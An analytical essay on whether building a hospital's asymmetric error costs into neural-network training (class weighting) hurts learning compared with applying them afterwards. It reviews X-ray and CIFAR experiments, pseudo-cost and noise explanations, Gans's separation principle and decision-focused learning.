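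An engineer who compared weighted training only with the ordinary network's unadjusted outputs would therefore see weighting help, and might conclude that it had improved what the network learned. But weighted training does worse than the ordinary network with adjusted outputs, which is the relevant comparison for learning. Autor suggests in his lecture slides that gains on benchmarks may mask misaligned incentives in this way.

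### Better probabilities, mostly similar decisions

The human objective is the utility, which improves only if better probabilities change decisions. Autor and colleagues therefore expected differences in utility to be smaller and noisier than differences in loss.

On CIFAR-10, the loss fell by 27% while the utility rose by 0.001. Cats carry 92% of the weight, and the standard test set contains 1,000 of them, so the gain amounts to classifying about one more cat correctly. The CIFAR-100 result is more convincing. The utility rose by 0.009, which is equivalent to classifying about two more of the 100 maple trees correctly, or about 180 more of the other 9,900 pictures, and all five ex post runs beat all five weighted runs.

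Among the X-rays, only the inverse-probability version shows as clear a gap in utility between the two methods. For pneumonia, the ranges just touch, with the worst ex post run and the best weighted run both scoring 0.296. For pneumothorax, the ranges overlap slightly. For cardiomegaly, the averages are equal, and the weighted runs have both the higher minimum and the higher maximum. These results roughly fit Elkan's 2001 conjecture that putting costs into training might make little difference compared with putting them into the decision.

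The tie on infiltration is probably weak evidence about learning. A network that answered "infiltration" for every X-ray would already earn 92% of the attainable points. The disease is so common and the objective so lopsided that better information could change few decisions.

The experiments count against the premise. Weighted training never produced a higher average utility, even though that is its whole purpose. The evidence that it makes decisions worse is weaker and comes mainly from the results for pneumonia, the inverse-probability weights and maple trees.

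### How far to trust the pneumonia result

Pneumonia, the paper's leading example, has the least test data. The test set is a fifth of the 91,324 images, or about 18,000, and at a prevalence of 0.3% only about 55 of those show pneumonia (45 to 65, allowing for rounding in the prevalence). The paper's scaling rule and class shares imply that the gain in utility, from 0.292 to 0.309, could have come from correctly identifying 5 to 13 more pneumonia cases, or 99 times as many other X-rays. The published averages do not show which.

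If a network catches about half of 55 cases, the number it catches will typically vary by about 4 from one sample of patients to another. Testing both methods on the same patients removes some of that noise from the comparison. The five runs don't show how much noise remains, because they all used the same patients and differed only in training. Testing on X-rays from a second hospital would be more informative than doing five more runs.

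Autor and colleagues also picked the best epoch of each run by looking at the test data. An engineer deploying a network would have to choose it on separate validation data. Both conditions benefit, so the practice doesn't obviously favour either, but taking the best of 40 scores inflates the result more for whichever method's scores fluctuate more. The utility does fluctuate, because one pneumonia case counts as much as 99 other images.

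Any reasonable rule for choosing the epoch would have given the same ranking on the pneumonia loss, because ex post weighting had the lower loss at every epoch in every run. The best losses came within the first ten epochs, which Autor and colleagues take as evidence that the weighted networks had trained for long enough.

The utility result is less secure. The epoch with the lowest loss was not always the one with the highest utility. Autor and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes of decision and the heavy influence of individual pneumonia cases. The loss of 0.749 and the utility of 0.309 may therefore come from different stages of training, so a hospital could not count on getting both from one network.

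### Was the weighted network given its best chance?

Rescaling the weights equalises the loss between the two conditions for a network that outputs the plain class frequencies. But a weighted network can lower its loss without using the pictures, by raising its output for the emphasised class. In the cat experiment, the loss starts at 2.30 in both conditions. If the network outputs 92% for "cat" on every picture and divides the rest evenly among the other classes, the weighted loss falls to 0.47, as calculated from the weights.

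Much less of the weighted loss therefore depends on learning to tell pictures apart. This fits the theory that weighting weakens the incentive to learn, but it also means that equal starting losses do not guarantee equally strong training on the pictures. A different learning rate might have suited the weighted networks better, particularly on CIFAR, where fine-tuning did not use Adam, which rescales steps automatically. Autor and colleagues used the standard settings and do not report searching for better ones in either condition. Their result applies directly to an engineer who adds weights and changes nothing else, which is probably common, but it doesn't show how well weighted training could do with careful tuning.

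### Two classes or many

The hospital's real question is whether to treat for pneumonia, which has two answers. Autor and colleagues note in an appendix that three of the four had earlier studied the two-class version and found effects in the same direction that were statistically significant but economically small. They infer that the misalignment grows with the complexity of the task.

This is possible, but the experiments do not isolate complexity, because the two-class and 15-class studies differ in more than the number of classes. When CIFAR goes from 10 classes to 100, the reduction in loss shrinks from 27% to 15%, while the gain in utility grows from 0.001 to 0.009, but the emphasised class also changes. A proper test would merge the 15 X-ray labels step by step into fewer classes, keeping the images, the network and the emphasised disease the same. Until someone does that, a hospital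 with a yes-or-no decision should expect the small effect from the two-class work, not the 7% from the table.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

As of October 2026, the paper appears to have no revised version, independent replication or published criticism of its experiments. Marx (2026), one of the four economists, lists it in his curriculum vitae of 20 March as "revise and resubmit" at the *Review of Economic Studies*, which means the journal has asked for changes but has not accepted the paper. Autor's slides from February repeat the pneumonia result without new data. The closest follow-up, by Gans, develops the theory but does not rerun the networks. The evidence that training on the objective can backfire in this way still comes from one group of researchers, using one collection of X-rays and two closely related collections of photographs.

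## Is a weaker incentive to learn the right explanation?

A weaker incentive to learn does not by itself explain why weighted training gave worse results. The weighted loss still falls whenever a network learns something new about the patients, only by less. If the network were limited only by what it can represent, training on the weighted loss would still reach the lowest weighted loss the network can achieve, however small the gains along the way. But Autor and colleagues found that training a different way reached a lower weighted loss. So something else must hinder learning, and a weak incentive does harm only because it fails to overcome that obstacle.

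The paper does not settle what the resistance is. It could be a difficulty built into learning, noise from a few heavily weighted cases, damage to the features a network extracts from images, or a penalty that engineers add to the loss. More than one could be true, but each would need a different remedy.

### Learning as if it were costly

Three of the four economists had already encountered the problem in *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025). They trained the same kind of X-ray network to answer a yes-or-no question about pneumonia, with weights in ratios of about 2.3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. They trained at least 400 networks at each ratio (the paper gives 400 in one place and 480 in another), using different random divisions of the 112,120 images. For each X-ray, they averaged the outputs of the about 96 networks that had it in their test set.

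Caplin and colleagues first checked whether the outputs suited the loss, a property they call loss calibration. Suppose a network outputs 80% for some group of X-rays. If changing those outputs to 60% would lower the average loss, the network is making poor use of what it has learned. When they sorted the X-rays into ten groups by output, the share of pneumonia in each group was close to what the formula for the best weighted output implies. So the weights set the choice incentive correctly. They point out that the averaging probably helped, because single networks are often overconfident.

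Next they tested a model called capacity-constrained learning, in which a network has a fixed set of things it could learn and training picks whichever gives the lowest loss. If this model is right, the networks trained on a given loss should do best on that loss, even after the outputs of networks trained on other losses are appropriately adjusted. The table gives the average losses, multiplied by 100.

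| Loss used for scoring | Trained at 2.3 to 1 | Trained at 9 to 1 | Trained at 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 1 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 9 to 1 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 99 to 1 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The networks trained at 2.3 to 1 did best on all three losses. On the 99-to-1 loss, they beat the networks trained on that loss by about 0.4%, a small gap but enough to reject capacity-constrained learning (*p* = 0.001).

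In the second model, costly learning, a network behaves as if training minimized the loss plus a "pseudo-cost" that depends on what the network learns but not on the loss function. The network may therefore fail to learn useful information if the pseudo-cost of learning it is too high. The pseudo-cost need not correspond to computing time or any other real resource.

One way to test this model is to swap the networks, so that those trained at 9 to 1 are scored on the 2.3-to-1 loss and vice versa. The pseudo-costs depend only on what the networks have learned, so their total stays the same. If the swap lowered the total loss, no pseudo-costs could explain why training had not produced that arrangement. In units of 0.00001, the swap would add 2.548 to the 2.3-to-1 loss and take 2.529 off the 9-to-1 loss, raising the total by 0.019. The model therefore passes this test, and it passes the tests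 for the other possible swaps by wider margins.

Passing by 0.019 is weak evidence. When Caplin and colleagues repeatedly resampled their X-rays, the model passed in only 53% of the samples. The test amounts to checking that the actual assignment of the networks to the three losses has the lowest total loss of the six possible assignments, so losses with no pattern at all would pass about one time in six. They argue that the test was nonetheless powerful because any other assignment would have failed it, but that is true of any data that pass, since only one assignment can be lowest, barring ties.

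The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the 9-to-1 loss by 1.01 would raise the saving from 2.529 to 2.554, and the model would fail. Yet the networks would hardly change, because Caplin and colleagues trained them with Adam, which cancels a constant factor in the loss.

### What does a pseudo-cost explain?

In a March 2024 version of the paper, Caplin and colleagues calculated which pseudo-costs would fit their results. The networks with the lowest weight on pneumonia had to have the highest pseudo-cost. This follows directly from the table, because those networks had the most useful information for every loss. The only way to explain why training on the other losses did not produce the same information is to suppose that it had a higher pseudo-cost. The pseudo-costs restate the puzzle in economic terms and do not identify anything in the network or its training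 that impedes learning.

The paper's explanation of where the pseudo-costs come from has changed. The first version, from October 2022, described them as the difficulty of learning the truth with the given training procedure and data. The 2024 version pointed to code that uses the loss to decide how much learning takes place, such as a rule that lowers the learning rate when progress stalls. This is hard to reconcile with a pseudo-cost that is supposed not to depend on the loss function.

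In the 2025 version, Caplin and colleagues compare pseudo-costs to implicit regularization. Large neural networks often do well on new data even when engineers have done nothing explicit to keep them simple. Researchers have proposed that training itself favours simpler solutions, as if the loss contained a penalty on complexity. The comparison seems apt, but researchers who study implicit regularization try to find out what that penalty is. A pseudo-cost would be similarly informative if it had a definite form. Caplin and colleagues suggest trying Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which would yield much sharper predictions. One could then estimate the pseudo-cost from three sets of weights and see whether it predicted what networks learned under a fourth.

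### A few heavy cases

A more concrete possibility is that weighting makes training noisier. An average in which a few cases count for most of the total is unreliable, because it depends heavily on which cases happened to be in the sample. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

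In the 15-class experiment, 3 in every 1,000 training images showed pneumonia. With a weight of 99 on each of those and 1 on the rest, the weights add up to 3 × 99 + 997 = 1,294, and their squares add up to 3 × 9,801 + 997 = 30,400. The effective sample size is therefore 1,294²/30,400, or about 55 for every 1,000 images, a reduction of almost 95%.

Autor and colleagues discuss a related explanation based on the Gauss–Markov theorem. Under this theorem, when all observations in a linear regression are equally noisy, weighting them equally gives the estimate that varies least from sample to sample. They reply that, if this were the explanation, the unweighted network should have performed better even without any adjustment to its outputs, but it performed worse.

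This reply doesn't work, because the theorem compares two estimates of the same quantity, and the raw outputs of a weighted and an unweighted network estimate different quantities. Once ex post weighting puts them on the same scale, the unweighted network performs better, as the noise explanation predicts. Autor and colleagues say in an appendix that the raw comparison "conflates an issue of misspecified predictions with their underlying information content".

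Still, Kish's formula probably overestimates the noise in a yes-or-no task. It assumes that cases differ only in their weights, but the gradient from each case also depends on the network's error. With respect to the score that the network converts into a probability, the size of the gradient is the weight times the distance between the output and the truth. If an untrained network outputs 50% for every patient, its error is the same size for all of them, so a sick patient's gradient is 99 times as large as a healthy patient's, and the formula applies.

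But suppose each network has learned only how common pneumonia is. The unweighted network outputs 0.3%, so a sick patient's gradient is 0.997 and a healthy patient's is 0.003, a ratio of 332 to 1. The weighted network outputs 23%, so its gradients are 99 × 0.77 = 76 for a sick patient and 0.23 for a healthy one, which is the same ratio. The few sick patients therefore dominate unweighted training as much as weighted training. Much of the extra noise would disappear once the weighted network had raised its outputs, which it can do without learning anything from the images.

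With 15 classes, the extra noise remains. When each network has again learned only how common the diseases are, ordinary training gives an image of pneumonia and one of infiltration nearly equal gradients at the score for the correct class, 0.997 and 0.895. With the 99-to-1 weights, the gradients are 76 and 0.92, so the pneumonia image has about 80 times as much influence as the infiltration image, including on parameters that the network uses for every disease. In batches of 16, only about one batch in 21 contains a pneumonia image, so the weighted network takes many small steps and an occasional large one based on a single patient. Adam makes this worse because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so the rare large gradients shrink the ordinary steps between them.

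This would explain why weighting did little harm in the yes-or-no experiments and more with 15 classes. Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity, but noise or differences in averaging could also produce it. Caplin and colleagues scored the average of about 96 networks, which removes much of the random variation between training runs, and found a gap of 0.4%. Autor and colleagues scored networks one at a time and found a gap of 7%.

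The four diseases in the 15-class experiment allow a rough check of the noise explanation. Kish's formula gives effective sample sizes per 1,000 images of 40 for cardiomegaly, 48 for pneumothorax, 55 for pneumonia and 124 for infiltration. Dropping the weights from training reduced the weighted loss by 4.5% for cardiomegaly, 6.2% for pneumothorax, 7.0% for pneumonia and 1.4% for infiltration. Infiltration has by far the largest effective sample and the smallest reduction, which fits the explanation. Among the other three, the reduction rises with effective sample size, which is the opposite of what the explanation implies, though their effective samples are fairly close in size.

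The incentive explanation seems to fit worse. If the two-class formulas roughly apply here, weighting removes most of the incentive to learn about patients whose risk is above 10%, and little or none for those at or below 1%. The damage should then have been greatest for infiltration, which appears in 10.5% of images, and least for pneumonia, but the opposite happened. However, the weighted loss is a poor test of this explanation, because where it gives little incentive to learn, it also registers little damage from failing to learn. A fair test would convert the weighted network's outputs back to ordinary probabilities and score them on the ordinary loss, but Autor and colleagues do not report that score.

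### Where the damage might be

An image classifier can be divided into two parts. Most of its layers turn the image into features, such as the texture of a patch of lung, and a final layer combines the features into a probability for each class. Years before the economists' experiments, machine-learning researchers had found signs that rebalancing the training data helps the final layer but harms the features.

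In long-tailed recognition, a few classes supply most of the images and many classes supply only a handful. A common remedy is to show the network rare classes more often or give them more weight in the loss. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang and colleagues trained the features and the classifier separately to see which of them the remedy improved. Sampling every image equally often, with no rebalancing, produced the best features. To get good results on rare classes, they only had to adjust the decision boundaries afterwards, either by retraining the classifier on balanced data or by rescaling its parameters without further training.

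Zhou and colleagues, in *BBN* (2019), also found that rebalancing works by improving the classifier. They built a network with one branch for features and one for classification, and gradually shifted its training from general patterns to the rare classes. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) credits both papers with showing that rebalancing or reweighting the training of the whole network makes its features worse. A survey, *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), calls it surprising that plain random sampling is the best way to train features.

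Cao and colleagues pursued the same goal differently in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss* (2019). They trained without reweighting until the network had good initial features, then began reweighting. This improved results on several benchmarks. They believed the delay avoided the drawbacks of reweighting, but said the precise theoretical reason for its success was unclear.

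These findings closely match ex post weighting, but Autor and colleagues cite none of the four papers by Kang, Zhou, Cao and Byrd (whose work comes next) and their co-authors. Autor and colleagues claim to be the first, to the best of their knowledge, to show that putting costs into training can be counterproductive for the final goal because it is counterproductive for the machine's own learning objective. Read narrowly, the claim may well stand. The long-tail researchers mostly wanted equal accuracy across classes and had no table of costs, and Kang and colleagues changed how often the network was trained on each image, which is not quite the same as changing the loss. Scoring both networks on the exact loss that one of them was trained to minimize is a sharper test.

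But the practical lesson, to learn first without rebalancing and adjust afterwards, was at least five years old. Caplin and colleagues had also anticipated much of it in their March 2024 version. They reported that the network's information gets worse when the weight on pneumonia is too high, and suggested that someone who considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm might still do better to train with equal weights. The 2025 paper adds a general formula for more than two classes and a much larger effect.

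The research on features also doesn't settle the cause. Features could be worse because the loss gives too little incentive to learn from common classes, or because a few heavily weighted images make training noisy. Either problem would affect the same layers.

### When weights stop mattering

However, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained various networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and found that the weights had a significant effect early in training, which then faded. After enough passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports similar experiments on simple two-dimensional data and unbalanced samples of CIFAR-10, with broadly consistent results.

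The likely reason is that a large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Once it classifies every training image correctly, it has no errors left to trade off against each other. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) studied linear models on data they can separate perfectly and found that the weights affect how fast training converges.

This seems to conflict with the X-ray results, where weighting changed the outputs as intended and made the loss worse, but those networks may have been in the phase where weights still matter. Byrd and Lipton also found that the effect of weights depends on when training stops, on batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside a network) and on regularization. Caplin and colleagues stopped training early, and both X-ray studies used batch normalization, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting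 for Machine Learning* (2024) lists among the things that partly restore the effect.

### Penalties that ignore the weights

Gans's explanation also centres on regularization. Engineers often penalize large parameters, a technique known as weight decay or L2 regularization, and this penalty stays the same size when they change the weights on errors. Gans argues that such controls pull outputs towards the middle. Suppose a hospital treats patients above some cut-off, and the X-rays distinguish a group just below it from a group well above it. If the penalty squeezes the two groups into nearly the same output, no later change to the cut-off can separate them again. The weights on errors then affect which distinctions the network keeps as well as where the cut-off lies.

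Byrd and Lipton provide some independent support. They found that L2 regularization restored part of the weights' effect, so the size of that effect depended on the strength of a penalty with no obvious connection to the weights. Dropout, which regularizes by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not interact with the weights in this way.

This seems unlikely to explain the results of Autor and colleagues. Their description of the X-ray training mentions no penalty on large parameters, although the code they adapted may contain one. They also trained for 40 epochs without stopping early. For CIFAR, they followed a published recipe that caps the size of each gradient during fine-tuning. The cap also doesn't adjust for the weights, and it would take effect more often if weighting produced larger gradients. That might contribute to the big gap in loss on the cat pictures,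 but they don't report how often the cap took effect.

Gans's formal model is broader than this explanation. Its cost of learning covers regularization, early stopping, limited data and limited capacity. The model also does not guarantee that weighting reduces learning. His condition for a reduction, relative to an ordinary loss with both weights equal to 1, holds only if neither class has a weight above 1. With weights of 99 and 1, the weighted loss gives a larger incentive to learn at every posterior, and in his model the network could learn more. So a fixed penalty could make weighted training either worse or better than ordinary training, depending on the scale of the weights, which engineers usually choose for convenience.

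### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing training runs may already contain some of the evidence. Autor and colleagues report losses only on test images. If the weighted networks also have a worse weighted loss on their training images, then training failed to minimize that loss, and a weak slope or noisy steps could be responsible. If they do better on the training images but worse on the test images, they have overfitted to a few heavily weighted patients, and sampling noise is the better explanation.

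If weak incentives are the cause, the weighted networks should also mainly confuse patients well above the 1% cut-off, such as those with risks of 40% and 60%, and still largely distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. If noise were the cause, there would be no reason to expect this pattern. The pneumonia test set is probably too small to show it, but the yes-or-no study tested all 112,120 of its images.

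One could isolate the effect of noise by giving the weight of 99 to X-rays chosen at random, whatever they show. On average, the loss would then be a constant multiple of the ordinary loss, so it would reward the same choices and the same learning. Only the noise would increase. The random weights would have to make the gradients vary as much as they do in weighted training, which Kish's formula alone can't reliably ensure. If the network then lost as much information as the weighted one did, noise would be enough to explain the loss of information, whereas a much smaller loss would make the incentives look more important. Comparing fixed random weights with weights redrawn every epoch would show whether the problem was noisy steps or overfitting to particular images.

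Replacing the final layer would show whether weighting damages the features or only the final layer. One would freeze the features from a weighted network, train a new final layer on them without weighting, and compare the result with ordinary training. If the gap remained, the damage would be in the features. Kang and colleagues did something similar for rebalanced sampling, so this test would require only a small change to established methods.

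Testing Gans's explanation requires a grid of training runs that vary the penalty and the overall size of the weights separately. If the explanation is right, the gap should depend on the penalty and shrink or vanish without one. The experiment would need either a carefully configured Adam or a different optimizer, because Adam can cancel the change in scale that the experiment is meant to study.

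Recent work only partly answers the question. The 2025 study of importance weighting was designed to check Byrd and Lipton's finding, and it appeared six months before Autor and colleagues' paper. Gans wrote after that paper, in January 2026, but his contribution is theoretical. On the present evidence, noise deserves at least as much attention as weak incentives, particularly in tasks with many classes. The random-weights experiment would take few resources to run on the same X-rays.

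## When should the objective be built into training, and when applied afterwards?

An engineer building the hospital's program today has to choose a method before anyone has settled why weighting did harm. Gans proves that training without the objective and applying it afterwards is at least as good for every possible user. Researchers who study delivery routes and stock levels have spent a decade developing methods that build the objective into training, and they have theorems to support this approach. The two sets of results seem to conflict mostly because they start from different assumptions about the model, in particular whether it is flexible enough to represent the truth.

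### Predictions that are worse for everyone

Suppose a network sorts patients into two equally large groups, one with a 10% risk of pneumonia and one with a 30% risk. Swapping a random quarter of the patients in each group would change the risks to 15% and 25%. The average risk would still be 20%, but the posteriors would be closer to it. Economists call this a mean-preserving contraction.

No hospital can gain from a contraction, whatever its utility function. A hospital with a cut-off of 12% would treat only the 30% group before the swap and everybody after it, so it would lose. With a cut-off of 5%, it would treat everybody either way and lose nothing. The expected utility of any single action is a straight line in the posterior. If a hospital always takes the best action, its expected utility follows the highest of these lines at each posterior, forming a curve that can only bend upwards.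 The average of such a curve cannot rise when the posteriors move closer together.

So if weighting caused a contraction, it would be bad for every user, including the one whose costs set the weights. To find out when it does, Gans treats training as if it chose the posteriors *Q* that minimize

E[*H*(*Q*)] + *C*(*Q*),

where *H* is the residual learning loss and *C* is a cost of learning that does not depend on the loss function. Let *H*₀ and *Q*₀ belong to ordinary training and *H*₁ and *Q*₁ to weighted training. His main assumption, the diminishing-value condition, is that weighting reduces the payoff to learning, and reduces it more for posteriors that are more spread out. With two classes, this means that *H*₁ − *H*₀ is convex, or equivalently that the weighted loss has no more curvature than the ordinary loss at any posterior.

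The proof of his Theorem 1 imagines exchanging the two sets of posteriors, much as Caplin and colleagues exchanged networks. Each set is optimal for its own loss, so the exchange cannot lower the total. The learning costs appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

E[*H*₁(*Q*₁) − *H*₀(*Q*₁)] ≤ E[*H*₁(*Q*₀) − *H*₀(*Q*₀)].

Because *H*₁ − *H*₀ is convex, its average is larger for posteriors that are more spread out, so *Q*₁ cannot be more spread out than *Q*₀. If one is a contraction of the other, *Q*₁ must be the contraction.

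Theorem 2 shows that contractions never help. Under the same assumptions, a user with any utilities does at least as well with the network trained without them. Gans calls this the separation principle. It would be especially useful to a hospital that expects its costs to change, or to a company selling one program to many hospitals, since each buyer could set its own cut-off without retraining.

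The proof also relies on a separate assumption that one network's posteriors are a contraction of the other's. This fails if one network is better at telling low-risk patients apart and the other is better at telling high-risk patients apart. Gans says that the restriction is substantive, but he thinks it is natural where a single setting, such as training time or model size, controls how much a network learns.

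### How often does the condition hold?

The diminishing-value condition holds only if neither class gets more weight than it had in ordinary training. Gans's limit of 1 on either weight applies when ordinary training gives both classes a weight of 1. If ordinary training instead gives both a weight of *c*, the ratio of weighted to ordinary curvature runs from *w*₁/*c* for patients with almost no risk to *w*₀/*c* for patients who are almost certainly sick, so neither weight can exceed *c*.

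That excludes any scheme that raises the weight on pneumonia and lowers all other weights to compensate, which is how Autor and colleagues rescaled theirs. If a condition like the two-class one applies to tasks with more classes, Gans's theorem does not cover the experiments that prompted it.

An engineer could satisfy the condition by dividing the hospital's weights by 99, giving pneumonia a weight of 1 and health a weight of about 0.01. If a fixed penalty limits learning, this would weaken the network's incentive to learn. But an engineer who used Adam without such a penalty would get almost the same network as before. That engineer cannot use the theorem to choose a method, because its conclusion depends on the scale of the weights. Gans acknowledges this dependence and says the condition "must be checked rather than taken for granted".

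He also describes a test that engineers can run on two trained networks, whatever the scale of their weights. They first calibrate both sets of outputs. Then, for each possible cut-off *k*, they calculate

E[max(*Q* − *k*, 0)],

the average amount by which a patient's risk exceeds the cut-off, counting patients below it as zero. For a hospital with that cut-off, this number is proportional to the benefit of treating the patients above it. If one network's curve is never below the other's, every hospital should prefer that network or be indifferent. If the curves cross, different hospitals should prefer different networks, and Gans's explanation of what weighting does is wrong for that case.

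Keeping the objective out of training still leaves a choice of which strictly proper loss to use. Gans compares the logarithmic loss with the Brier loss, which squares the distance between the output and the truth. In their usual forms, the logarithmic loss has at least twice the curvature at every posterior, so under his assumptions it leads to more informative predictions. Multiplying the Brier loss by a large enough constant could overturn the comparison.

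### One predictor for many objectives

Computer scientists have pursued a form of the separation principle that does not rely on a cost of learning. In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues sought a single predictor that could serve a family of loss functions. Someone with a particular loss would adjust each output in a simple way, much as the hospital applies its cut-off. The result should do about as well on that loss as the best model in some reference class, even if that model was trained specifically for it.

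They proved that such predictors exist for a broad family of convex losses and that one can train them, given a method for finding weak patterns in the data. The predictor must be multicalibrated, meaning roughly calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as older patients or X-rays with a particular shadow. The reference class determines the groups.

The guarantee is relative to that reference class, so an omnipredictor built to match simple models may miss patterns that only a complex model could find. It may also have to be more complex than any of the models it matches, because it must preserve every distinction that matters for at least one of the losses. An engineer restricted to small models may therefore still need to consider the objective during training.

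### Training on the cost of the decision

The opposing approach, decision-focused learning, trains a model on the quality of the decisions that its predictions lead to. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) gives the example of a delivery company that predicts the travel time on every road and passes the predictions to a program that finds the fastest route. Ordinary training penalizes the squared error on each road, so an error on a road that no sensible route would use counts as much as an equal error on a road that determines which route is fastest.

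Their alternative, the SPO loss, measures how much worse the chosen route turns out to be than the best one. If *c* is the vector of true costs, *ĉ* the vector of predicted costs, and *w*(·) the decision that the route-finder makes for given costs, the loss is

*c*·*w*(*ĉ*) − *c*·*w*(*c*).

Under the SPO loss, predictions can be far off without penalty, as long as they lead to the right decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with a choice between two roads whose travel times depend on one measurement, such as the weather. The true relationships are curved, but the model is limited to a straight line for each road. When the lines are fitted to 20 observations by least squares, they follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the wrong road over a range of conditions. The lines fitted with the SPO loss look nothing like the data, but they cross almost exactly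 where the true curves do and lead to no wrong decisions on the 20 observations.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot minimize the SPO loss. A small change in a prediction usually leaves the route the same, so the loss is flat nearly everywhere and jumps when the route changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on a convex upper bound, which they call SPO+. They prove that minimizing SPO+ also minimizes the SPO loss if the distribution of costs is known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. Training can still be slow because these methods often have to solve the decision problem, such as routing, repeatedly, as Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*.

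The hospital faces the same difficulty on a small scale. Its actual objective is to minimize a total penalty, with 99 points for each missed case and 1 for each false alarm. That total is also flat except where a patient's output crosses the cut-off. The weighted logarithmic loss is a smooth substitute, but it still rewards distinctions that affect no decision, such as between a 40% risk and a 60% risk.

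In experiments on finding shortest paths, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that their method's advantage generally grew as the model became more misspecified. A model family is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth, for example when straight lines have to represent curves.

### What misspecification changes

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) examines where the advantage reverses. It compares fitting a model by maximum likelihood, which for a classifier means minimizing logarithmic loss, with choosing the parameters whose decisions do best on the objective, averaged over the data. It measures regret, which is how much worse the resulting decision does on that objective than the best possible one.

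If the model family contains the truth and there is plenty of data, it is better to fit the model by maximum likelihood and apply the objective afterwards. Building the objective into training approaches the right answer at the same rate, but for any level of regret, maximum likelihood is no more likely to exceed it. Building the objective into training is better if the family does not contain the truth.

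Which method does better depends on whether the model family contains the true model. If it does, the methods differ only in how precisely they find it, and a classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, implies that in large samples no standard method is more precise than maximum likelihood. If it doesn't, ordinary training by maximum likelihood settles on the model that fits best overall, which may not be the one that leads to the best decisions. Training on decisions moves toward the model in the family that does.

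*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows how much information direct training can discard. In its simplest example, an action pays off on average whenever a measurement *x* is below some unknown cut-off, and the data record *x* and a noisy figure for the payoff. Estimating first uses the size of every payoff to locate the cut-off. Direct training only picks the cut-off that would have made the best decisions on past cases, so it cannot distinguish between two cut-offs in the same gap between neighbouring measurements, which would have led to identical decisions. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, ten times as much data reduced regret by a factor of about 10 with estimation first and less than 5 with direct training.

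The same reasoning applies to class weights. Logistic regression is a simple model that adds up evidence and converts the total into a probability. If it describes the X-rays correctly, then in the long run, training it with the 99-to-1 weights only adds a constant, ln 99 or about 4.6, to every patient's total. The hospital could have added that constant itself after training without weights. The weights also make the estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases have a large influence on them.

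Even if every real model is misspecified, decision-focused learning does not always do better than estimating first. Hu and colleagues compared the two on a 5-by-5 grid of streets with 40 segments, whose average costs depended on five measurements through a complicated polynomial. They used SPO+ as the decision-focused method because minimizing the decision cost directly was not feasible. Estimating first did better with a model containing the right polynomial terms. SPO+ did better with a linear model, although its routes were sometimes still poor. With a flexible kernel model, which could only approximate the truth, estimating first again did better and came close to the results for the correct model.

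So a little misspecification need not matter, and if the engineer can use a more flexible model, doing so may help more than changing the loss. But Elmachtoub and Grigas found that a linear model trained with SPO+ beat a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, even when the true relationship was far from linear. Flexible models need enough data to be accurate, so flexibility alone does not guarantee that estimating first will work better.

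Hu and colleagues also point out that the guarantee for SPO+, the loss that engineers actually train on, requires a model family that contains the true model. In that situation, they expect estimating first to do better anyway. Decision-focused learning has most to offer when the family doesn't contain the true model, but training on SPO+ may not lead to the best decisions then.

### Three groups of patients and two outputs

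A simplified version of the hospital's problem shows why a limited model might need the objective during training. Suppose the patients fall into three equally large groups, with pneumonia risks of 0.1%, 2% and 10%. Under the 1% cut-off, the hospital should treat the 2% and 10% groups but not the 0.1% group. But the model can report only two values, like a checklist with a single yes-or-no question, so it has to merge two of the groups. The best it can do for those two is to report a value based on their average risk.

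Training with the ordinary logarithmic loss merges the lower two groups, because the overall average loss is then 0.1472, compared with 0.1539 for merging the upper two. Merging the lower two gives them an average risk of 1.05% and an average loss of 0.0583, and leaves the 10% group with a loss of 0.3251. Merging the upper two gives them an average risk of 6% and an average loss of 0.2270, and leaves the 0.1% group with a loss of 0.0079.

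With weights of 99 and 1, the best outputs are 51% for the merged lower groups and 92% for the 10% group. Their weighted losses are 1.406 and 3.098, and the overall average is 1.970. Merging the upper two groups instead gives outputs of 9% for the lowest group and 86% for the merged groups, with losses of 0.333 and 2.744. The overall average is then 1.940, which is lower, so weighted training merges the upper two. The table, calculated from the same formulas, includes the third possibility, and its last column uses the hospital's own costs.

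| Groups merged | Ordinary loss | Loss with 99-to-1 weights | Patients treated | Expected cost per 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 2% | 0.1472 | 1.970 | Everyone | 2,879 |
| 2% and 10% | 0.1539 | 1.940 | The 2% and 10% groups | 1,979 |
| 0.1% and 10% | 0.1660 | 2.368 | Everyone | 2,879 |

After ordinary training, the hospital treats everyone, because the model's output of 1.05% is just above the 1% cut-off. Weighted training gets every decision right and cuts the cost by 31%. No adjustment after ordinary training can match this, because the model has given the 0.1% and 2% groups the same output. The result does not depend on 1.05% being so close to the cut-off. If the average were just below 1%, the hospital would wrongly leave the 2% group untreated.

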